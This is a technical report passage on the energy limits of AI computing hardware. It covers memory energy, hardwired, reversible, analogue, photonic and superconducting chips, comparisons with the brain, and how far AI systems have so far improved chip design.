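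Katti and colleagues don't say which precision their 100 fJ floor applies to. At 16 bits, where the B200 uses 440 fJ, it would leave room for a roughly fourfold gain. But neither of the two sources they cite is good evidence for that floor. Marinella and Agarwal's *Efficient reservoir computing with memristors* (2019) is a two-page comment on a different kind of hardware. The paper by Ho and colleagues gives an efficiency ceiling that corresponds to 3.4 fJ at 16 bits and 0.2 fJ at 4 bits. It also lists about 150 fJ for a 16-bit operation, but that is the energy used by chips of the time.

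### The energy cost of moving data

All these estimates are for logic circuits. Ho and colleagues' formula includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic units and omits the energy needed to fetch numbers from memory. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University made this energy use widely known in a 2014 lecture that gave figures for 45-nanometre chips.

| Operation on a 45 nm chip | Energy |
|---|---|
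| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | about 4 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from a small on-chip memory (8 kilobytes) | 10 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from a larger on-chip memory (1 megabyte) | 100 pJ |
| Read 64 bits from DRAM, the separate main memory | 1,300 to 2,600 pJ |

Fetching a number from DRAM took hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. Even moving a number a short distance within the chip could take more energy than the arithmetic, so AI chips are designed to use each number many times. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes how Google's AI chips pass numbers from neighbour to neighbour through a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, using each number they fetch more than a hundred times. This reduced the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

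*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives Horowitz's DRAM figures as typical of modern chips, but they are out of date. Google engineers later updated his table for 7-nanometre chips. According to Cadence, a chip-design software company, they found that energy efficiency had improved 6.3-fold for DRAM, 1.3- to 2.4-fold for on-chip memory and 2.6-fold on average across all operations. Horowitz's DRAM range works out at 20 to 41 picojoules per bit, so a 6.3-fold improvement lowers it to between 3 and 6.5.

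High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM beside the processor in most AI chips, is in the same range. *RPU* (2026) gives 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, the type in the B200, while *LLMET* (2026) uses 5.74. A measurement on real chips supports the higher figure. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a demanding test on three NVIDIA H200 chips, the memory drew up to 248 of the chip's 700 watts. That is at least 6.5 picojoules per bit, because the memory can deliver at most 4.8 terabytes per second.

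The energy that reading memory adds to each operation depends on how many users share the read. At 5 picojoules per bit, reading a 4-bit weight takes 20 picojoules, and the chip does two operations with that weight for each user. With one user, memory therefore adds 10 picojoules per operation, 150 times what Rubin's arithmetic uses. Memory and arithmetic use equal energy when 150 users share each read. If arithmetic reached Ho and colleagues' 4-bit ceiling and memory did not improve, that number would rise to about 47,000.

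Sharing also doesn't reduce the energy needed to read the record of each user's text. In the earlier example of a rack serving 870 people with Kimi K2.6, reading the trillion weights takes 20 joules per step, or 23 millijoules per user. Reading each user's record, which is about 0.3 gigabytes, takes another 12 millijoules per token, however many people the rack is serving.

*Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) calculates that memory uses at most 6% of the power while a chip processes a long prompt and up to 33% while it generates the answer. The second figure assumes that the logic runs at full power, so memory's share may be higher. If memory uses a third of the energy, even perfectly efficient arithmetic would reduce the energy per token only threefold.

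### Can memory use less energy?

Most of the energy used to fetch data from memory goes on moving it. In the energy model behind *RPU*, opening a row of DRAM cells takes 0.18 picojoules per bit and the connection to the processor takes 0.25. Most of the remaining 3 picojoules goes on moving the bit across a memory chip, at 0.2 picojoules per millimetre, and down through the stack. A smaller, shorter stack therefore saves energy. *RPU* proposes one that uses 1.45 picojoules per bit. It costs 1.8 times as much per gigabyte but provides five times the bandwidth per dollar. Each stack holds only 768 megabytes, so operators would need many more of them to hold a large model.

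Designers can also put the memory directly on top of the processor, which greatly increases bandwidth but may not save much energy. The design in *Upright DRAM on Logic* stands the memory chips on edge and uses 13% less energy per token than HBM beside the processor. Nearly all of the saving comes from finishing sooner, so that the logic runs for less time. The memory's energy use falls only from 44.7 to 43.9 millijoules per token, because it reads the same data and only the last connection is shorter. Heat is also a problem, since the package draws 2.25 kilowatts at 45 terabytes per second. With power limited to 2 kilowatts, the design served the largest model tested three times as fast as the conventional design, but at 1.2 kilowatts it was 28% slower.

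With larger on-chip memory, most data travels a much shorter distance to the processor. The on-chip memories in *LLMET* use between 0.5 and 2.8 picojoules per bit. Ordinary on-chip memory takes up a lot of space, and at sizes of a gigabyte or more the wiring needed to reach all of it becomes impractical, so the paper proposes stacking 128-megabyte layers of a denser type. The Groq 3 LPU, which NVIDIA already sells alongside Rubin, reads its on-chip memory at about 80 terabytes per second but has only about 500 megabytes of it, according to Hashrate Index. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights would take about a thousand of these chips to store.

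Engineers can also move some of the arithmetic to the memory, which is called processing in memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) describes several versions, including Samsung and Marvell products that attach processors to ordinary DRAM. The data then travels a much shorter distance, but the DRAM still has to read its own cells. In *Sangam* (2025), a simulated design of this kind, each memory chip uses 1.7 watts for reading and 0.19 watts for the added logic. Data access still accounts for 80% to 95% of the energy.

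These savings could matter more than making arithmetic even more efficient. Suppose that memory takes a third of the energy used to write an answer and that logic becomes 130 times more efficient. Total energy then falls threefold with today's memory, or sevenfold with memory as efficient as the small stacks in *RPU*. It falls 26-fold if reading a bit takes a tenth of the present energy, which would mean keeping nearly all the data in the most efficient on-chip memory.

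## Which kinds of computer could go beyond ordinary silicon?

Better memory cuts the energy a chip spends fetching a model's weights. A chip doesn't need to fetch them if its makers build the weights into the circuit, and one company already sells access to such a chip. Other engineers want to recover the energy in a chip's signals instead of letting it turn into heat, or to replace digital arithmetic with a physical process that gives the same answer. Working examples of nearly all these machines exist, but the largest gains people quote for them, from thousands to tens of millions of times, come from calculations.

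### Chips built for a single model

Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, made the HC1, a chip that runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Taalas lists 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres of silicon. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, co-founder Ljubisa Bajic reports that the chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems and uses a tenth of the power. A reviewer who tried the public demo got 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per second on ordinary questions, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026). To match 17,000 tokens per second, an ordinary chip would have to read at least 51 terabytes per second from memory, even with 3-bit weights, and NVIDIA's Rubin reads 19.2.

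Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won't remove the biggest bottleneck* gives 353 tokens per second per user for NVIDIA's B200 on the same model, which makes the HC1 48 times as fast. This ratio is a poor guide to energy use, because a GPU saves energy by serving many users at once. In one SemiAnalysis test, raising a GPU's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut its total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

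The HC1 apparently uses about 250 watts, so it produces 68 tokens per joule. A B200 serving one user at 353 tokens per second on a kilowatt would produce 0.35 tokens per joule, almost 200 times fewer. But NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists 18,370 tokens per second per GPU for this model when the chip can process requests in large groups. At 1 to 1.4 kilowatts, the B200 then produces 13 to 18 tokens per joule, and the HC1 produces only four or five times as many. This ratio is rough because the two tests use different prompts. It is larger if the HC1 can work on several users' tokens at once, with each token in a different layer of the model.

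The most detailed public design for a larger model comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, worked out how to wire in GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with 4-bit weights. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. Instead of multiplying each of 2,880 inputs by its own weight, the circuit sends all the inputs that share a weight to the same place, adds them, and multiplies once:

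ax₁ + ax₂ + … + axₙ = a(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

This replaces 2,880 multiplications with 16. The weights are then a pattern of wires in the chip's upper metal layers. That matters for cost because chip makers print each layer through a stencil called a photomask, and a full set for an advanced chip costs about $30 million. Liu and colleagues estimate that hardwiring this model the obvious way would need $6 billion of photomasks. With their method, the 16 chips in the system share 60 of their 70 masks. The team estimates $184 million for the first version and $44 million for each update of the weights.

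Nobody has built this system. Liu and colleagues calculated from a detailed circuit layout that it would produce 36 tokens per joule, 1,047 times as many as an H100. But the H100 in their comparison produces only 45 tokens per second, which is typical of a GPU serving one user. NVIDIA has reported more than a million tokens per second for the same model on a large system. If that system had between one and four 72-GPU racks of about 140 kilowatts each, it produced 2 to 8 tokens per joule, and the hardwired design would produce 5 to 20 times as many.

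The cost comparison changes even more. Eight of the hardwired systems would produce 2 million tokens per second for about $186 million. On the same assumption about NVIDIA's result, two to eight racks could match that output for $15 million to $60 million at Rubin's price. The fixed cost pays off only when the owner spreads it over several times more output.

Wiring in the weights also leaves much of the energy use unchanged. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the hardwired arithmetic uses only a quarter of each chip's 308 watts. Most of the rest goes to storing and reading the record of each user's text and to links between chips.

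A new model needs new chips. Taalas says that it changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers and can have the new chip in about two months (CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026)). That is fast for a chip, but if the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, newer models on ordinary chips will wipe out a tenfold saving in eleven months. A chip that arrives two months after its model would have an advantage for nine months, while the earlier hardware cost calculations assumed four years of use. The HC1 does accept small add-on sets of weights, which can adapt the model to a task without a new chip.

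Model size is another obstacle. At the HC1's density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 chips, each with different wiring. The HC1 also compresses its weights to 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic admits makes the answers worse. His next generation of chips uses standard 4-bit numbers.

Google has reportedly rejected fixed weights for its own chips because of their short life. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture* describes a compromise that fixes part of the model's structure in silicon but leaves the weights changeable. Google's engineers project that this chip would produce six to ten times more tokens per unit of energy than Google's newest chips, and it would arrive in 2028 at the earliest. AMD seems more optimistic about the Taalas approach. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy the company and would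 combine its technology with AMD's GPUs.

### Reversible and adiabatic computing

The hardwired chips still turn nearly all of their signal energy into heat, so the CMOS ceiling applies to them. A reversible computer could dissipate less energy per operation than even the Landauer limit, because it never erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that any computation can be done reversibly.

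The building block of a reversible computer can be a three-input gate, later named after Tommaso Toffoli. It leaves the first two bits alone and flips the third if both are 1. Using the gate twice restores the original bits, so it loses no information. If the third bit starts as 1, it ends as the NAND of the other two, and engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates. But every gate leaves unwanted bits behind, and clearing them would release the heat that the design was meant to avoid.

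In Bennett's solution, the computer runs the program forwards and keeps every intermediate result. It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the program backwards, which returns the intermediate results to their starting values without erasing anything. Only the input and the answer remain. This takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation, and a lot of memory.

In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by doing more computation. The computer divides the program into 2ⁿ segments, keeps only n + 1 checkpoints at a time, and repeatedly runs the segments between them forward and backward, for a total of 3ⁿ segment runs. A program of 1,024 segments needs 11 checkpoints and 59,049 runs, 58 times as many as usual. Designers can also choose any intermediate balance between memory and computation.

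Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers the charge in its wires. An ordinary gate connects a wire of capacitance C to a fixed voltage V and later to ground, and loses CV² over the two steps. If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, much longer than the wire's natural charging time RC (R is the resistance), the loss in each step is only about

(RC/t) × CV²

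Letting the voltage fall gradually returns most of the charge to the supply. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The total loss is a tenth of the usual CV² when t = 20RC and a hundredth when t = 200RC. The logic has to be reversible because a circuit can return a wire's charge smoothly only if it still holds a record of whether the wire was charged.

The formula leaves out leakage current, which flows the whole time, so even a very slow circuit loses energy. With leakage included, the total loss is a/t + bt, where a depends on the resistance and b on the leakage. The loss is lowest, at 2√(ab), when t = √(a/b), and running more slowly than that wastes energy.

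Running chips slowly is uneconomical at present prices because the buyer needs more silicon for the same work. Supporters of reversible computing answer that heat already limits how densely engineers can pack circuits. At a tenth of the speed and a tenth of the energy per operation, a layer of circuits produces a hundredth of the heat. A stack of 100 such layers would give ten times the output of one ordinary layer for the same heat. Stacking helps the buyer only if the extra layers cost very little to make.

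Measured energy savings are small so far. In the late 1990s a group at MIT built Pendulum, a complete reversible processor, which showed that the logic works. In 2012 AMD sold a processor that recycled part of the energy in its clock signal, cutting the clock network's power use by up to 24%. In 2025 Vaire Computing, a British-American company, tested Ice River, a chip that recovers energy from simple logic circuits made in a standard factory process. Vaire reported savings of less than twofold, and its target is 4,000-fold over ten to fifteen years. Michael Frank, who co-wrote the estimate that conventional CMOS can improve only tenfold, has joined the company.

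The power supply is a large part of the difficulty, because it has to raise and lower the voltage billions of times a second and recover the energy each time. This usually takes a resonant circuit, which passes energy back and forth and loses roughly 2π/Q of it in each cycle, where Q is the circuit's quality factor. Coils small enough to fit on a chip typically have a Q of 10 to 20, so circuits that use them lose roughly 30% to 50% per cycle, regardless of what the logic does. A thousandfold saving would need a far better resonator as well as transistors with very little leakage.

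### Analogue and thermodynamic computing

An analogue computer represents numbers as physical quantities, such as voltages, instead of strings of bits. For example, a grid of resistors can store a model's weights as conductances. If the inputs are voltages, the current through each resistor is its input voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet. The grid can do thousands of multiplications in one step without moving the weights.

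IBM's HERMES research chip works like this, storing weights in a material that changes its resistance when heated. Katti and colleagues list its energy efficiency as 9.76 trillion operations per joule in its fast mode and 2.48 trillion in its more precise one. The B200, a digital chip, reaches 9 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The analogue chip's best measured efficiency is therefore roughly equal to the digital chip's, not orders of magnitude higher, though the comparison is a little unfair to HERMES because it uses a much older manufacturing process.

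Analogue computing is limited partly by its precision. Random noise blurs an analogue signal, and averaging the noise away takes time and energy. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels a circuit must tell apart, which takes about four times the energy. A digital multiplier's energy grows more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of bits. Analogue computing therefore works best at low precision, which is also where digital chips have made most of their recent gains.

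Thermodynamic computers use the noise instead of fighting it. Whitelam (2025), in *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, simulated a network of 74 fluctuating units, each of which moves according to

dx/dt = −μ × ∂V/∂x + thermal noise

Here V is an energy landscape set by the connections between units, and μ sets how fast the units respond. The pixels of a handwritten digit tilt the landscape, and the units drift toward lower energy while noise perturbs them. After a fixed time, the largest of ten output values gives the answer. Whitelam trained the connections so that the units would follow the activity of an ordinary neural network.

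That ordinary network needs 26,432 multiply-and-add steps per digit. At one picojoule per step, a figure from 2014, it uses 26 nanojoules, or about 5 × 10¹² kT. Whitelam estimates that a physical version of the thermodynamic network would use about 10⁵ kT, mostly for supplying the inputs and perhaps the connections. The ordinary network therefore uses more than ten million times as much energy. In simulation, the thermodynamic network identified 92% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.3% for the ordinary network.

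Whitelam's calculation leaves out converters, and nobody has built the device. A good converter uses roughly a picojoule to turn one digital number into a voltage, or a voltage into an 8-bit number. If the 784 input pixels and ten outputs are all digital, conversion alone takes about 0.8 nanojoules. That reduces the energy advantage from more than ten million times to 33 times. At its rated 4-bit efficiency, Rubin would use about 3.5 nanojoules for the digital version, reducing the advantage to about four times.

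Larger networks would keep more of the gain. A layer with n inputs and n outputs needs n² multiplications but only 2n conversions, so the most an analogue layer can save is

n × (energy per digital multiply-and-add) ÷ (2 × energy per conversion)

With Rubin's 0.13 picojoules per multiply-and-add and one picojoule per conversion, that is about 17-fold for n = 256, the size of the grids in HERMES, and about 650-fold for n = 10,000. The larger layer would need 100 million connections, all accurate enough to use. Sensors can avoid part of the problem, because a camera's signal is already analogue.

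Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, asks what physics would allow if engineers removed all such overheads. The paper treats each layer as a set of springs that pull the units towards the right answer. For any input there is exactly one resting position. The Landauer limit comes from memory with two or more stable states, so it doesn't apply here, and a network that changes slowly enough needs no energy at all. At finite speed the energy is at least

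E ≥ d × kT × Γ × (τ_L/τ)

where d is the number of units in the widest layer, Γ measures how clearly the signal stands out from the noise, τ is the time allowed and τ_L is the network's natural response time, which grows with the square of the number of layers. At the fastest useful speed this comes to about kT per unit of width.

| Energy per token, model with 65 billion weights | Joules |
|---|---|
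| Present hardware | 1 |
| Landauer limit, erasing 16 bits per operation | 10⁻⁸ |
| Tkachenko's bound at the fastest useful speed | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Tkachenko's bound at very low speed | 0 |

The second and third rows differ mostly because a digital chip uses energy for each of about 10¹¹ operations, while the physical network uses energy only to move about a million units. In simulations of a tiny network, the energy used came within 4% of the stronger version of the bound, and accuracy collapsed when the energy fell to the level of thermal noise. But the model leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones and needs a constantly changing record of the user's text. Tkachenko also points out that conversion, control and memory use most of the energy in real machines today.

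Two companies have made hardware. One of them, Extropic, builds circuits that output a random 0 or 1, with odds that depend on the neighbouring circuits. Repeatedly updating a large grid of these circuits produces samples from a pattern the grid has learned, such as pictures of clothes. Extropic projects that such a chip could match a GPU on a simple set of black-and-white clothing images with 10,000 times less energy. Tkachenko correctly calls this a projection, while De describes it as a result the hardware achieved. Each circuit uses about 2 femtojoules per update, some 50,000 times Tkachenko's bound for one unit. Comparing the chip's energy use with a GPU's on tiny images is also a weak test, because GPUs are very inefficient at such small tasks.

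Normal Computing built a circuit board with eight connected cells that inverts matrices. When the connections encode a matrix A, noise makes the cells' voltages fluctuate together in a pattern given by kT × A⁻¹, so measuring the fluctuations gives the inverse. The method worked on the board, though any ordinary chip could invert the test matrices almost instantly. In August 2025 the company announced that it had finished designing its first silicon chip, CN101, and sent it for manufacture.

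Some papers include a penalty for conversion, but they assume its size. De reduces a calculated gain of 2 × 10¹³ by a factor of 1,000 for converters, which leaves about 10¹⁰, and then reports 10⁷ without explaining the other factor of 1,000. A conversion overhead of a picojoule per number is so far above kT that energy use depends almost entirely on the number of conversions, and small errors in the physics hardly matter.

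### Light and superconductors

Light can also do multiplication, for example by passing through a material whose transparency represents a weight. In 2022 researchers at Cornell University used light to recognise handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy, using less than one photon per multiplication, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of light energy. That figure excludes the laser's losses and the energy used by the detectors and electronics.

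In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described a complete photonic processor that ran standard language and image models at close to ordinary accuracy. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, about a third of the B200's rated 16-bit efficiency. Most of the industry now uses light to carry data between chips, where the signal travels far enough to save more energy than the conversion uses.

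Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance, but existing designs have to be cooled to about 4 kelvin. Researchers at Yokohama National University built an adder that combines superconductors with adiabatic switching, and in 2019 they measured 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switching element. This is below the Landauer limit at room temperature, but it is 24 kT at the circuit's temperature. Real refrigerators need several hundred to a thousand joules to remove one joule of heat at 4 kelvin. At a thousand joules, each switching operation uses 1.4 attojoules including cooling, compared with 30 to 50 for one of today's best transistors.

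So the measured circuit still shows a twenty- or thirtyfold gain per switch after counting the energy used for cooling. The same group made a simple 4-bit processor with about 20,000 switching elements and estimated that it would be 80 times more efficient than a comparable silicon chip, cooling included. By comparison, an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Superconducting elements are far larger than transistors, and no one has made a dense superconducting memory that could hold a large model. If the model's weights stay in memory outside the refrigerator, moving them in uses energy that superconductors can't save.

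*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) avoids this by wiring the weights into a small superconducting chip. Letting the owner change the weights would take 6.8 to 11 times as much logic, plus storage. Taalas faced the same choice, but making the weights changeable adds more area to a superconducting chip because each switching element is so large.

### How efficient is the brain?

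The human brain runs on about 20 watts. To compare it with a chip, someone has to estimate how much digital computing would match what it does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. His central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J

One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each receives roughly 0.1 to 1 signals per second, so the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, imitating them all takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

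| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Lightmatter's photonic processor | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| HC1, producing tokens | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| SpiNNaker2, a brain-inspired digital chip | 6.4 × 10¹² |
| HERMES, fast mode | 9.8 × 10¹² |
| Loihi 2, Intel's brain-inspired digital chip | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Rubin, rated 4-bit speed | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, central estimate | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |

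On the central estimate, the brain is about three times as efficient as Rubin running at its rated speed. Chips in real use do much worse than their ratings, so the brain's practical lead is larger, perhaps a hundredfold. On the lowest estimate, chips are already more efficient than the brain. These comparisons depend on what counts as an equivalent operation, because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic.

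Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued in a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong that the brain is close to the physical limits for a computer of its kind. If the brain uses 20 watts to send 10¹⁴ signals a second, each signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, almost 70 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Cannell argued that one bit is the wrong comparison because a synapse does something like an analogue multiplication. By the noise argument above, 8 bits of precision takes about 2¹⁶ charge carriers, which at about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each use 10⁻¹⁴ joules in total. Signals also have to travel through wiring, which Cannell argued requires a minimum energy per unit of length. Together, these energy requirements would leave the brain little room to become more efficient.

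Measurements support Cannell's emphasis on wiring. Katti and colleagues report that the grey matter of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses about 3 watts, including 1.67 watts for communication and only about 0.05 watts for computation.

The critics disagree about how firm these minimums are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed to the thousands of ions that a neuron pumps in and out to send a signal, which looks wasteful compared with moving a few electrons. Others who replied on LessWrong in 2023 criticised the wiring estimate. It treats a signal as a series of tiny steps that each need a minimum amount of energy, but cables and optical fibres carry signals over long distances without using that much energy at every step. The 10⁻¹⁶ joules estimated earlier for sending a bit along a centimetre of wire is 2,000 times less than the brain uses per synaptic signal.

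Cannell's assumption of 8-bit precision is also doubtful. A 2015 study of rat synapses by Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that a synapse's size could store about 4.7 bits. At 5 bits, Cannell's minimum for a multiplication falls 64-fold. His argument is strongest for warm, irreversible machines that compute with noisy analogue parts and slow chemical signals. It doesn't establish a limit for computers in general, and he sets reversible computing aside as impractical.

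Ordinary silicon may also become more efficient than the brain. Ho and colleagues put the ceiling for 4-bit chips at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, about 90 times the central estimate for the brain. If chips can improve only tenfold from the B200, as Frank and Edwards argue, they would be about twice as efficient as the brain.

The brain saves energy partly by working slowly. Its signals are about a tenth of a volt, most neurons fire around once a second or less, and each synapse stores its own weight locally. A chip could copy all of this, but its owner would have to buy an enormous amount of hardware, most of which would be idle at any moment. The brain can work that way because growing another synapse takes almost no resources.

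## How much have AI systems improved chip design so far?

Any improvement to ordinary silicon, or replacement for it, has to go through a design process that takes years. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a new leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million. AI systems have cut some parts of this work from months to hours, but they have improved the chips themselves much less, mostly by 3% to 25% on one part of a chip.

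### How engineers make a chip

Architects first choose a chip's main parts, such as arithmetic units and memories, and how data will move between them. Engineers then write the logic in a language such as Verilog, which looks like software but describes circuits that all run at once. They call this description RTL (register-transfer level). Verification engineers simulate it to look for bugs. In physical layout, software turns the description into logic gates, and engineers use more software to place the gates, wire them together and check that every signal arrives in time. The finished layout then goes to a factory, a step called tape-out.

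| Stage | What it produces | Usual time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A specification | Shares about 15% of engineering time with layout |
| Logic | RTL code | About 25% of engineering time |
| Verification | Evidence that the code works | About 60% of engineering time |
| Physical layout | A drawing of every layer of the chip | Shares about 15% of engineering time with architecture |
| Fabrication | Photomasks, then chips | About $30 million for the masks, and several months |

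Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article on the chip-design industry, takes the 25% and 60% figures from ChipAgents, a company that sells AI agents for this work. Krishna and colleagues similarly estimate that verification accounts for over half of total spending.

Verification takes so long because nobody can fix a manufactured chip with a software update. A second tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and delays the chip by months. The design tools also give slow feedback. A change that looks better when software converts the code into gates can look worse after layout, and finding out may take days.

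### AlphaChip and the placement dispute

The best-known AI result in chip design concerns layout. A typical block of a chip contains up to a few hundred large components called macros, mostly memories, and millions of small gates. The positions of the macros largely determine how long the wires are. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google treated placement as a game for one player. A neural network puts one macro at a time on a grid. After the last one, ordinary software places the gates in groups, and the network receives a score:

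score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires need the same space, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. The network lays out a block many times and learns which placements lead to good scores, a method called reinforcement learning. Google first trained it on up to 20 earlier blocks so that it would need less practice on a new one. The researchers reported that it could lay out a block in under six hours, compared with months for human experts, and that its layouts were at least as good in power, speed and area.

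Google named the system AlphaChip in 2024 and published results for three generations of its AI chip, the TPU. AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in the first, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. The wires in its layouts were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in those by Google's engineers. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, written by an investor in Goldie and Mirhoseini's new company, credits AlphaChip with shaping four generations of TPU.

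Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing software. Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had praised the work in *Nature* but later retracted his commentary. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts of Google's public code and tested it on open designs. It usually did worse than simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer bad ones. Human experts and a commercial tool from Cadence also generally beat Google's code. Cheng and colleagues also found that the code used a starting layout from commercial software to group the gates, and that the wires became up to about 10% longer without that layout.

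Igor Markov of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, argued in *Communications of the ACM* (2024) that Google had withheld the data needed to check its results and had compared AlphaChip with weak versions of rival methods. A group inside Google had also argued for stronger baselines in 2022, but Google did not publish the group's paper.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that Cheng and colleagues had not first trained the system on earlier blocks, had used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many GPUs as Google, and had stopped training too soon. The test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, much older than those used for TPUs. Google's team repeated its training without the starting layout and found no loss of quality. *Nature* investigated the original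 paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

Google's complaint that AlphaChip wasn't given practice on earlier blocks is fair, since learning from them was central to the method. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison on TPUs, because Google keeps those layouts secret. The dispute is mostly about whether AlphaChip beats other automatic tools. It matters less for how much AI improves a chip, because even Google reports wires only 3% to 6% shorter in the blocks that AlphaChip placed.

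### Smaller circuits at Google and NVIDIA

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version with automatic tests, and builds on the best ones. When researchers applied it to the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, it removed some unnecessary bits. Google's engineers checked the change and adopted it. According to DeepMind's white paper, the software that converts the code into gates had independently found the same saving. AlphaEvolve therefore found it earlier in the process but probably didn't make the finished chip any smaller.

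NVIDIA has reported larger gains on individual circuits. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* summarises a talk that NVIDIA's Bill Dally gave with Jeff Dean in March 2026. Whenever NVIDIA moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 small standard components, such as gates and memory latches. This used to take eight engineers about ten months, but an AI system called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU. One part of NVCell proposes layouts, and another fixes violations of the factory's rules, such as wires that are too close together. According to Dally, the results match or beat the human designs in size, power and speed.

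PrefixRL, another NVIDIA system, designs arithmetic circuits such as adders. An adder has to pass carries from one column to the next, as people do when adding by hand. It can combine these carries in many orders, and the order affects the circuit's speed and size. PrefixRL learns to choose orders that meet a speed target with less area and power. Its 64-bit adder takes up 25% less area than one from standard design software. Dally described its circuits in general as 20% to 30% better than human designs.

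These circuits are already in chips on sale. In 2022 NVIDIA reported nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits in the generation of GPUs that includes the H100. But even if each of those circuits had 5,000 transistors, which is a lot for an adder, together they would make up less than 0.1% of the transistors in an H100. Shrinking them by a quarter would hardly change the chip's total size or power use.

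NVIDIA also trained language models, ChipNeMo and BugNeMo, on its internal documents and the code for its past GPUs. The models answer engineers' questions, write short pieces of code and summarise bug reports. Dally's team is trying to speed up verification, the longest stage of the design process, but he said that designing a whole GPU from a prompt is a distant goal.

### Agents that design a whole chip

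In 2026 several groups gave AI agents most or all of the job of designing a small processor. In an earlier attempt in 2023, researchers in China trained a system to produce a processor's logic from examples of its inputs and outputs. The resulting chip, CPU-AI, was manufactured on an old 65-nanometre process and ran at 300 MHz, according to TechPowerUp. The researchers put its performance close to that of an Intel 486 from about 1991.

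The newer agents use general language models. Krishna and colleagues, at the startup Verkor, gave their agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor, along with manuals, design tools and a reference simulator called Spike. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and then wrote the Verilog with a test for each part. It ran programs on both its design and Spike and compared what each wrote to memory. In one case the results differed because the new processor did not discard instructions it had already fetched when the program jumped elsewhere. The agent traced the mistake and fixed it.

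After 12 hours the agent had several complete layouts. The fastest, VerCore, runs at 1.48 GHz in simulation, below the specified 1.6 GHz. It measures 2,809 square micrometres without its cache memories, and an H100 has about 290,000 times that area. Verkor has not manufactured it, and Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* points out that the 7-nanometre process in the simulation is an academic model that no factory uses.

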